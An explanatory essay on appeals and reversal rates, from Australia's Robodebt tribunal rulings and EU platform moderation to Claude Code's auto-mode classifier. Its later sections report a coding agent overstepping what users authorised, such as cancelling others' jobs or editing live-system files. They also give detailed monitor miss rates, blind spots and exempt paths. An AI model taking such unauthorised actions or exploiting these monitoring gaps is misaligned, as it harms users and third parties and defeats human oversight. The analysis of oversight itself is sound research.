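Human Services argued that it was entitled to continue because tribunal members disagreed about averaging. The argument had some merit, because a tribunal decision settles the case in front of it and does not bind other members as a higher court's ruling would. Members can also be wrong, and a single mistake would be very expensive if any one of them could halt a national programme.

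The argument is much weaker after hundreds of rulings. The Commission found that the 114 decisions accepting averaging had not considered the legal provisions that might make it unlawful, so they were poor evidence against Carney's reasoning. The department also helped prolong the disagreement by neither asking a court to settle the question nor telling members about the earlier rulings. An agency that thinks a tribunal is wrong should have to appeal, and if it doesn't, it has little excuse for treating the question as open.

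The Australian Government has since accepted the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024 and must publish decisions that its president considers legally significant. Under the Act in the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), the president can also refer important cases to a guidance and appeals panel. Other members, except judges, must take the panel's guidance into account.

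The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) recommends that agencies report to senior managers every quarter on how often the tribunal overturns their decisions and why. None of its three recommendations sets a point at which an agency must stop making such decisions. In October 2024, the Department of Social Services announced that it would review debts affected by another method of assigning income to fortnights, and that it would follow its own reading of the law rather than a tribunal ruling from that August.

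### When repeated reversals should stop a process

A halting rule would have to count reversals by reason, so that unrelated mistakes do not trigger it. Suppose an agency must pause a method when the tribunal rejects it in at least 5 of 10 consecutive decisions. If members reject it with probability $p$, independently of one another, the chance of a pause is

$$P = \sum_{j=5}^{10}\binom{10}{j}p^j(1-p)^{10-j}$$

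If members wrongly reject a sound method one time in ten, the chance of a needless pause is about 0.16%, or one in 600 batches of ten. At the 79% rejection rate in the Robodebt cases, the chance of a pause is about 99%. Both figures assume that members rule independently, which is too generous because five of the Robodebt rulings came from Carney alone. The rule should therefore require rejections from several members.

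An agency could avoid the trigger by settling awkward cases before anyone rules on them, so settlements have to count toward it too. Up to 81% of cases about benefit decisions settle at the tribunal's second review, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the agencies it examined did not generally track why cases settled.

Once the count reaches the limit, the agency should stop raising and collecting debts by that method. Someone who is not responsible for the agency's savings target should then have a fixed time, perhaps 60 days, to change the method or take a test case to court. Meanwhile, staff could recalculate 100 randomly chosen debts from pay records. This would estimate the error rate to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish a method that usually works from one that usually fails. If the method usually fails, the agency should reopen old cases without waiting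 for people to appeal, as Michigan did. The sample would not show whether the method is lawful, so the agency would need a court ruling even if most of the debts were accurate.

Pausing debt collection mostly delays money that the government can collect later, but if a company pauses an AI overseer's blocking rule, an agent could permanently delete a customer's records. A company whose reviewers keep reversing the same kind of block should therefore send those actions to a person or a different model while it repairs the rule, rather than allow them all.

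## Online platforms and AI accounts: what reversal rates reveal

In Australia, hundreds of reversals were strong evidence against one method because the tribunal kept giving the same reason. Online platforms reverse millions of decisions a year for many unrelated reasons. European law requires them to publish the totals, but these alone show very little about how often platforms are wrong.

### From automated removal to an outside body

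A platform's software scores each new post by how likely it is to break a rule. It can remove a post without human review if the score is above a threshold, and send less certain cases to a person. Users can also report posts, and an account that keeps breaking the rules may be suspended.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets users in the EU challenge these decisions. Five of its articles set out most of the procedure.

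| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 17 | Tell the affected user which rule it applied, on what facts, whether it used automation and how to appeal |
| 20 | Accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision |
| 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified outside body if the user takes the dispute there |
| 15 | Report complaints, reversals and the possible error rate of its automated tools |
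| 24 | Report the outcomes of outside disputes, and send its statements of reasons to a public database |

Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This doesn't clearly mean that a person must read every complaint. A platform could have a model recommend an outcome and a staff member approve it, which is a weak check if staff approve nearly everything.

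Users can complain when a platform removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. Unlike appeals in most public agencies, these complaints can therefore expose both wrongful removals and failures to remove.

According to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, the European Commission's provisional view is that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes it hard for users to submit explanations or evidence with an appeal. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, Meta's second reviewer often sees only what the first one saw and is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

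### The arithmetic of a reversal rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 3% of the removals, and 30% of those appeals succeed. That makes 30 appeals and 9 reversals. If all 9 reversals were right, at least 0.9% of the removals were wrong.

Let $a$ be the share of removals that users appeal, $r$ the share of appeals that succeed, and $u$ the unknown share of unappealed removals that were wrong. If the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, the error rate for all removals is

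$$e = a\,r + (1-a)\,u$$

Since $u$ can be anything from 0 to 1,

$$a\,r \;\le\; e \;\le\; 1 - a(1-r)$$

With these figures, the error rate could be anywhere between 0.9% and 97.9%, because the only removals known to be right are the 21 that the reviewer upheld. The appeal figures don't rule out the top of that range, though it is implausible that 98% of a platform's removals are wrong.

The lower limit also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. If only six of the nine reversals were right, the limit falls to 0.6%. If the reviewer sometimes rejects good appeals, the 21 upheld removals may also include mistakes.

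A random sample of the other 970 removals would greatly narrow the range. Suppose trusted reviewers read 200 of them and find that 16 were wrong. Then $u$ is about 8%, and the overall error rate is about 8.7%, give or take roughly three percentage points. In this example, appeals corrected only about one in ten wrong removals.

A worse appeals system can have a higher reversal rate. Imagine two platforms that each remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. On the first, appealing takes an hour, so 50 people appeal and 40 win. On the second, appealing takes one click, so 500 people appeal and 80 win. The first platform's reversal rate is 80% and the second's is 16%, but the second has corrected twice as many mistakes.

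### TikTok and YouTube

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and reversed the original decision, at least in part, in 39.1% of them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report the outcomes.

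TikTok received 15.4 million complaints and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them, while YouTube received 7.0 million and reversed 9.6%. TikTok may have made more mistakes, but its reviewers may also have been more lenient, or its users may have appealed only when they had a good case.

YouTube does more than most platforms to discourage unfounded complaints. It issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months, according to Maynard. Shavell's theory predicts that penalties will leave mostly well-founded appeals, so YouTube's low reversal rate is surprising. YouTube may receive unusually many unfounded complaints, or its reviewers may reject valid ones. Penalties could also deter people with good cases who aren't sure they will win.

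TikTok's reversals are hard to reconcile with its accuracy rate. In the same half-year, it removed 112 million pieces of content in the EU, 93.8% of them automatically, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. That implies about 2.5 million wrong automated removals, but TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. If all of these were removals, the other 4.6 million must have come from the roughly 7 million non-automated removals, which would mean that about two-thirds of those were wrong.

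The two sets of figures more likely cover different decisions. Complaints can also concern suspended accounts, reduced visibility and reported posts that TikTok left up. The error rates that Article 15 requires would be useful only if a platform said which decisions it rechecked, how it chose them and how many of those decisions users had appealed.

### Reversals without a review

Users who lose a complaint, or skip that step, can go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which began with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. It covers six platforms and lets users submit disputes for free. It checks whether the platform followed its own rules, but its decisions are not binding.

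Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made 10,285 decisions and ruled against the platform in 9,092 of them, or 88%. But in 7,378 of those cases the platform had not sent the content within 30 days, so the Centre found for the user by default without judging whether the platform had been right. In the 2,907 cases it reviewed, it overturned the platform's decision in 59%.

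| What the user disputed | Cases reviewed | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Content the platform left up | Over 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | Roughly 5,000 |

Defaults are less common for content left up, partly because the Centre can view it through the user's link. The Centre cannot see a removed post or a suspended account unless the platform supplies the evidence. Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions.

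The cases behind the 35% figure for accounts were therefore selected twice. Users chose which suspensions to dispute, and platforms then determined which of those the Centre could review. A platform could send only the cases it expected to win, much as American states chose which food assistance papers federal reviewers saw. There is no evidence that platforms do this, and they sometimes say they cannot find the content. Still, the reviewed cases prove only about 50 wrongful suspensions among more than 5,000 eligible disputes.

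In Maynard's analysis, platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025, compared with 39.1% of internal complaints. He suggests that stronger cases reach the outside bodies or that platforms judge their own decisions too leniently. Default decisions may also explain part of the outside rate. If they count as losses, the rate could be high even if platforms win most cases that someone reviews.

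The 63% figure for content left up has a different bias. Campaign groups submitted many of these posts, including over 1,000 of the reviewed cases, because they believed the posts broke the rules, so the figure doesn't measure what share of all posts left up are violations. The cases are still useful for finding where platforms are weak. Appeals Centre Europe found that most of the violating posts submitted by a Slovak group were hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed.

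Even users who win on the merits often see no change. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on these groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Reversal counts should therefore be reported with the number of posts and accounts that platforms actually restored or removed.

### The Oversight Board's 65 decisions

Meta's Oversight Board can do more about a faulty rule, though it hears very few cases. Meta created the Board to review its content decisions and funds it through an irrevocable trust. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, and Meta must respond publicly to its wider recommendations within 60 days.

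The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, a short form the Board uses when Meta has admitted its mistake after learning of the appeal. The Board picks cases that raise important questions, so the share it overturns is not a useful measure of Meta's error rate.

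The Oversight Board is valuable because its recommendations can change rules that affect many posts. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people on its list of dangerous individuals. The word led to more removals than any other single word. The Board recommended allowing it when a post showed no sign of violence and did not praise such people. After Meta changed the rule, the Board's staff found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The comparison had no control group, so events in the news may explain some of the increase.

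The Board has made 317 recommendations and says that Meta has carried out, made progress on or already does 74% of them. Published information shows full or partial implementation of 107, about a third. Requiring published evidence is a stricter test than the one used for the veterans' board, where a judge's promise to correct an error counted as compliance.

In the second half of 2025, the Board also agreed to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

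### Banned users of AI systems

AI developers also suspend accounts, and some use their own models to detect violations. Anthropic runs classifiers built from its Claude models over users' conversations with Claude, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says its Safeguards team can then investigate.

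Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Earlier figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025) and, for late 2025, from the article *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which repeats the company's counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
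|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

If the reversals in 2026 were right and concerned that period's bans, at least 0.37% of the bans were wrong. The share could be as high as about 97%, because Anthropic upheld only about 356,000 bans on appeal and nobody appealed the other 11 million. Many of those may have been fake accounts created in bulk, whose owners would open new ones instead of appealing. Others may have belonged to people who gave up. The figures don't show how large each group is, but reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans could.

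Between late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's account bans and the appeals against them both grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew about 25-fold. Banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, so more frequent appeals do not explain the faster growth in reversals. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or different kinds of users may have appealed. Asking today's reviewers to decide a random sample of the 2025 appeals again would show whether review standards had changed.

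According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company uses classifiers and reasoning models to find violations and lets users appeal by email or through its support service. That page gives no counts of bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes EU figures in separate data files, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

Appeals can fail when one fault affects many accounts. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user called rvarella wrote that a bug had reportedly deactivated accounts and that OpenAI was rejecting appeals without explanation. The reply confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts, and anyone still locked out was asked to open a support ticket. The thread doesn't establish how many valid appeals failed. But once a company knows a bug caused wrongful bans, it should find and restore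 every affected account without waiting for appeals, much as Michigan's unemployment agency reopened its old fraud findings.

### Sampling what nobody appealed

Meta now has people relabel a sample of its removals, whether or not anyone appealed. It uses the results to estimate precision, the share of removed content that broke the rules (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The measure covers most removals but not all.

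Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide results, in which more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. About one removal in ten was therefore wrong. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. This figure is much lower because Meta divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which were never at risk of removal.

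Precision is a much better guide to wrongful removals than a reversal rate, but it still depends on how Meta's own labellers interpret its rules. The veterans' board showed how forgiving an institution's own reviewers can be. Meta could test whether its labellers are too forgiving by giving some of the sampled posts to outside reviewers without telling them what the labellers decided.

Measuring misses requires sampling the content that stayed up. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, before Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. They captured the tweets within ten minutes of posting and had native speakers label a representative sample of 540,000. Five months later, they checked which tweets were still online.

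About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to be gone than other tweets, which suggests that many had disappeared for reasons other than moderation, such as users deleting them. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to be gone. Appeal counts could not have revealed this, because people seldom appeal a decision to leave their own tweet up, and many of these tweets may never have been reviewed.

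Only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three. Finding rare misses by random sampling therefore means reviewing many tweets, but software can help choose which ones. The classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested were too inaccurate to remove tweets on their own, but the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores contained half of all the hateful ones. Human labellers agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact figures depend on what they counted as hateful.

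### Meta's decision to remove less

In January 2025 Meta chose to miss more violations in return for fewer mistaken removals. It had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal and severe violations. For lesser ones, Meta would usually wait for someone to report the post. He called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

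Meta also raised the confidence its systems needed before removing a post and in some cases required several layers of review, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). How many more violations a higher threshold leaves up depends on where the threshold was before. Suppose a system removes posts that are at least 60% likely to break a rule, and the company raises the threshold to 90%. Posts scored at 75% now stay up. If the scores are accurate, the system leaves up three violations for every harmless post it spares at that level. That may be acceptable for mild insults but far too harmful for threats.

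Some of Meta's other changes could reduce mistakes with fewer downsides. Meta switched off automated systems that made too many errors until it had finished working on them, and gave other classifiers more information. Better information can reduce false alarms without adding misses.

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter it had cut them by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and its removals for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors,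 removals* (2025).

Suppose Meta had made 1,000 removals, 150 of them wrong, and then made half as many at the same error rate. It would have made 75 mistakes and could say it had halved them, although 15% of removals were still wrong. To cut mistakes by 75% while halving removals, it would have to lower the error rate to 7.5%. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), worldwide precision had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. The December 2024 estimate implied 80–90%, which suggests that Meta's removals became more accurate, though it may not have measured the two figures in the same way.

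Appeals and restored posts also fell in early 2025. That fits a decline in mistakes, but it would also happen if Meta had removed fewer posts with the same accuracy.

The evidence on missed violations comes from prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content views that go to rule-breaking posts. In the first quarter after the change, bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose further and was about three times as prevalent by mid-2026.

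| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

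The policy change caused some additional misses. Meta blamed its efforts to reduce mistakes for a further rise in graphic content in the second quarter of 2025, and took steps to limit it. It is impossible to tell how much of the full increase came from the policy, because in the third quarter Meta retrained the people who label the samples. If Meta had asked them to relabel some of the 2024 samples, it could have separated a rise in graphic posts from a change in their standards.

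In Europe, user reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38% in the first half of 2026 from the previous half-year, while every major category of report on Facebook fell by more than 10% (Drecksler, 2026). Meta had promised to keep filtering terrorist content automatically, so the 2025 change is not an obvious cause of the rise on Instagram. Users may also have become more willing to report.

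Meta now uses AI both to remove content and to measure what remains. It says large language models helped reduce adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. In March, it announced that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence. If the models that remove posts and the models that label the sample used for measurement miss the same images, measured prevalence will fall further than actual prevalence. Meta could check this by having people label a random part of the sample without seeing the models' labels.

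## Claude Code: an AI overseer for a coding agent, with people as the last resort

Anthropic bans an account only after its owner has done something, but in Claude Code, its coding agent, it also uses a model to judge actions before they happen. Claude Code works on a programmer's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and reach other systems. In auto mode, a separate model, the classifier, decides whether Claude may take each risky action, and the programmer gets involved mainly after repeated blocks. Anthropic and outside researchers have published enough error rates to estimate what each layer of oversight adds.

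### Approval fatigue

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who see many requests stop paying attention to what they approve.

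A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which is more telling, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the rest, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to prevent this.

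*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, and the study had no direct measure of its quality.

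Many Claude Code users avoided permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and many of these rules would let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For those users, auto mode adds a check they didn't have before.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. It later became the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

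### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude can usually read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. The edits skip the check because programmers can inspect and undo them through version control, which keeps a history of a project's files. Users can also write rules that allow particular commands, forbid them or require approval, and most of these rules apply before the classifier runs. The classifier handles most of what remains, including other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

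The overseer starts with a fast check that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If this check raises no objection, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the overseer rereads the same material, reasoning step by step, and its second answer decides whether the action goes ahead. The second check can correct a hasty judgement, but it has no new evidence.

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands. Anthropic removed Claude's explanations so that they could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier commands, because they might include hostile instructions from a file or web page. When Anthropic tried including both the explanations and the results, the classifier became worse at catching overreach.

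The drawback is that the classifier often lacks facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude picks a job number, the classifier may not be able to determine whose job it is. Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps. For example, Claude Code now tells the classifier whether there is any unsaved work before a command that could discard it.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

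Some runs have no user to ask. In the original design, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the action stays blocked but Claude keeps working. An unattended run may therefore have no human layer.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the two checks on ordinary actions by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had overreached, and on invented attempts to send private data to outsiders.

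| Test | Actions | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As in the first section's example, an action is blocked only if both layers flag it. The second check cleared about 95% of the fast check's false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the fast check had caught.

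The 17% figure is very uncertain because it comes from a test of only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

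In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change may not mean that Claude can overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Dangerous actions are rare, so most blocks may still be wrong. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then with both checks about five in six blocks would be mistakes, compared with 99 in 100 with the fast check alone. The second check makes auto mode usable, but users still need a way to challenge a block.

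Repairing the classifier can also introduce new mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic synthetic attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the user's systems. On a separate set of examples, the revised classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

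### Who can appeal a block

The second check runs on every flagged action whether or not anyone objects, so it is not an appeal. Claude can propose a different action, but it can't appeal to the classifier in the usual sense because the classifier does not read its arguments. This prevents agents from filing unlimited appeals, but it also means the classifier misses the occasional good argument.

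The user can appeal in two ways. One is to tell Claude that the action is allowed, which gives the classifier new evidence. The message has to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the project branch that Claude would overwrite. This permission normally covers only that action.

The other is to open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one, which lets Claude try it again. Here the user is both the person appealing and the judge. That is reasonable when only the user's own files are at risk, but less so when the action could delete a colleague's work or expose a customer's data, because the colleague or customer has no say in the decision.

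Users can't appeal some blocks within auto mode. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes "soft" blocks, which a user's stated intent can clear, from "hard" ones, which it can't. The built-in hard rule covers leaks of sensitive data. A user who still wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

As with most appeals against blocks, nobody is prompted to challenge the actions that the classifier allowed.

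The explanations users see for a block have become more useful. In September 2026 most sessions showed only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". According to current documentation, the reason now usually names the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". This gives the user something specific to answer and would let a company count blocks by rule, much as Social Security counted its remands by error code.

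An approval allows only one action, so the same mistake can recur. If blocks recur, users can add an exception or list a destination as trusted. Anthropic says repeated blocks of the same destination usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

If false alarms were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always have a common cause, either because the classifier keeps making the same mistake or because Claude keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. The handover brings in a person when one answer could fix several errors.

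### The same commands, judged by people and by the classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. This is a seeded item, which has a known right answer and is placed among other work to test the reviewer. The command never ran, whatever the tester decided.

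The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier had allowed. These figures imply that both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
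| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and a person both blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked 110. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone.

Let $D_c$ be the share of dangerous commands that the classifier catches, and $h$ the share of its misses that a person catches. Together they catch

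$$D = D_c + (1-D_c)\,h$$

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so $h$ is about 5%, well below the 13.6% that people caught overall. People would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. If the 1,053 trials were independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than one time in a hundred. The trials would be less independent if many testers saw the same few commands.

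The most likely explanation is that some commands looked harmless to both the classifier and the people. But even if their mistakes had been independent, total detection would have risen only to 90.5%. The larger problem is that people caught so little overall. A person attentive enough to catch half of the classifier's misses would raise detection to 94.5%.

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the extra protection would also require people to judge about 175,000 requests for each additional dangerous command they stopped.

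The result is much worse if a person can overrule the classifier. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it had blocked. If they had been given the final say on each block and had answered the same way, only 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13%, would have been stopped. People should catch more in a real handover, because it is rarer than an ordinary request and comes with a warning. Anthropic could test this by placing seeded items among the actions it hands over.

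### Fatigue within a session

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. This reviewer drift within a single session fits the idea that repetition wears down attention.

Some of the fall may instead have occurred because the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked through fastest, and they might have missed the dangerous command at any point. Comparing testers who saw the command at randomly chosen points, whatever their pace, would separate the two explanations.

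Fatigue is also not the whole story, since even early in a session people approved about five dangerous commands in six.

### How far the experiment applies to real work

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Programmers may check a command more closely if it could delete their own files. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

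The commands were also clearly dangerous. That makes the people's result more worrying, but it may make the classifier look better than it is, because its mistakes in March were mostly about permission rather than danger. The comparison counts only misses, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% therefore means little without a false alarm rate for the same version of the classifier.

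In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that automated checks are better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hostile instructions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

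These are shares of flagged sessions, which may differ from the shares of all sessions. Suppose there were as many manual sessions as auto mode sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 auto mode ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage among flagged ones.

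Users also chose their own mode, and some chose manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he changes live infrastructure. Choices like his would make manual sessions look more dangerous even if the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions probably contain more actions, which would bias the comparison the other way. The real sessions are therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

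### Ambiguous requests

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in April with 128 administrative requests written for the study, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. Many requests were vague, and the permitted targets looked much like the forbidden ones. For instance, a user might ask Claude to cancel the stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers when only some of those jobs were the user's own.

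Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 87%.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Read by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| Exempt file edits | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
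| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The exempt edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. The test systems kept their records in project files, and Claude sometimes edited those files when it couldn't find the usual command. In ordinary programming, the user could reverse such an edit later, but the exemption is much riskier where a project file controls a live system.

Even among the actions it read, the classifier blocked only 30% of the unauthorised ones, and it blocked 32% of the authorised ones, so a block gave almost no information about whether Claude had overstepped. Claude completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 38 without any checks.

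As Ji and colleagues stress, their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict the 17% from March. They deliberately chose unclear cases, while Anthropic collected overreach that had happened in its employees' work. A miss rate depends on the mix of cases, so neither figure is the classifier's general miss rate.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks in November with a newer version of Claude Code. The classifier missed 13 of 24 unauthorised actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). The fairest comparison for the 54% is the earlier 70%, because both figures exclude actions that skipped the classifier. With only 24 actions, the improvement could be chance. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier missed 10 and then 16.

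Similar checkers from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Qwen missed 93% and 80% of their own agents' unauthorised actions. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person with the same information could not have known that those actions were forbidden.

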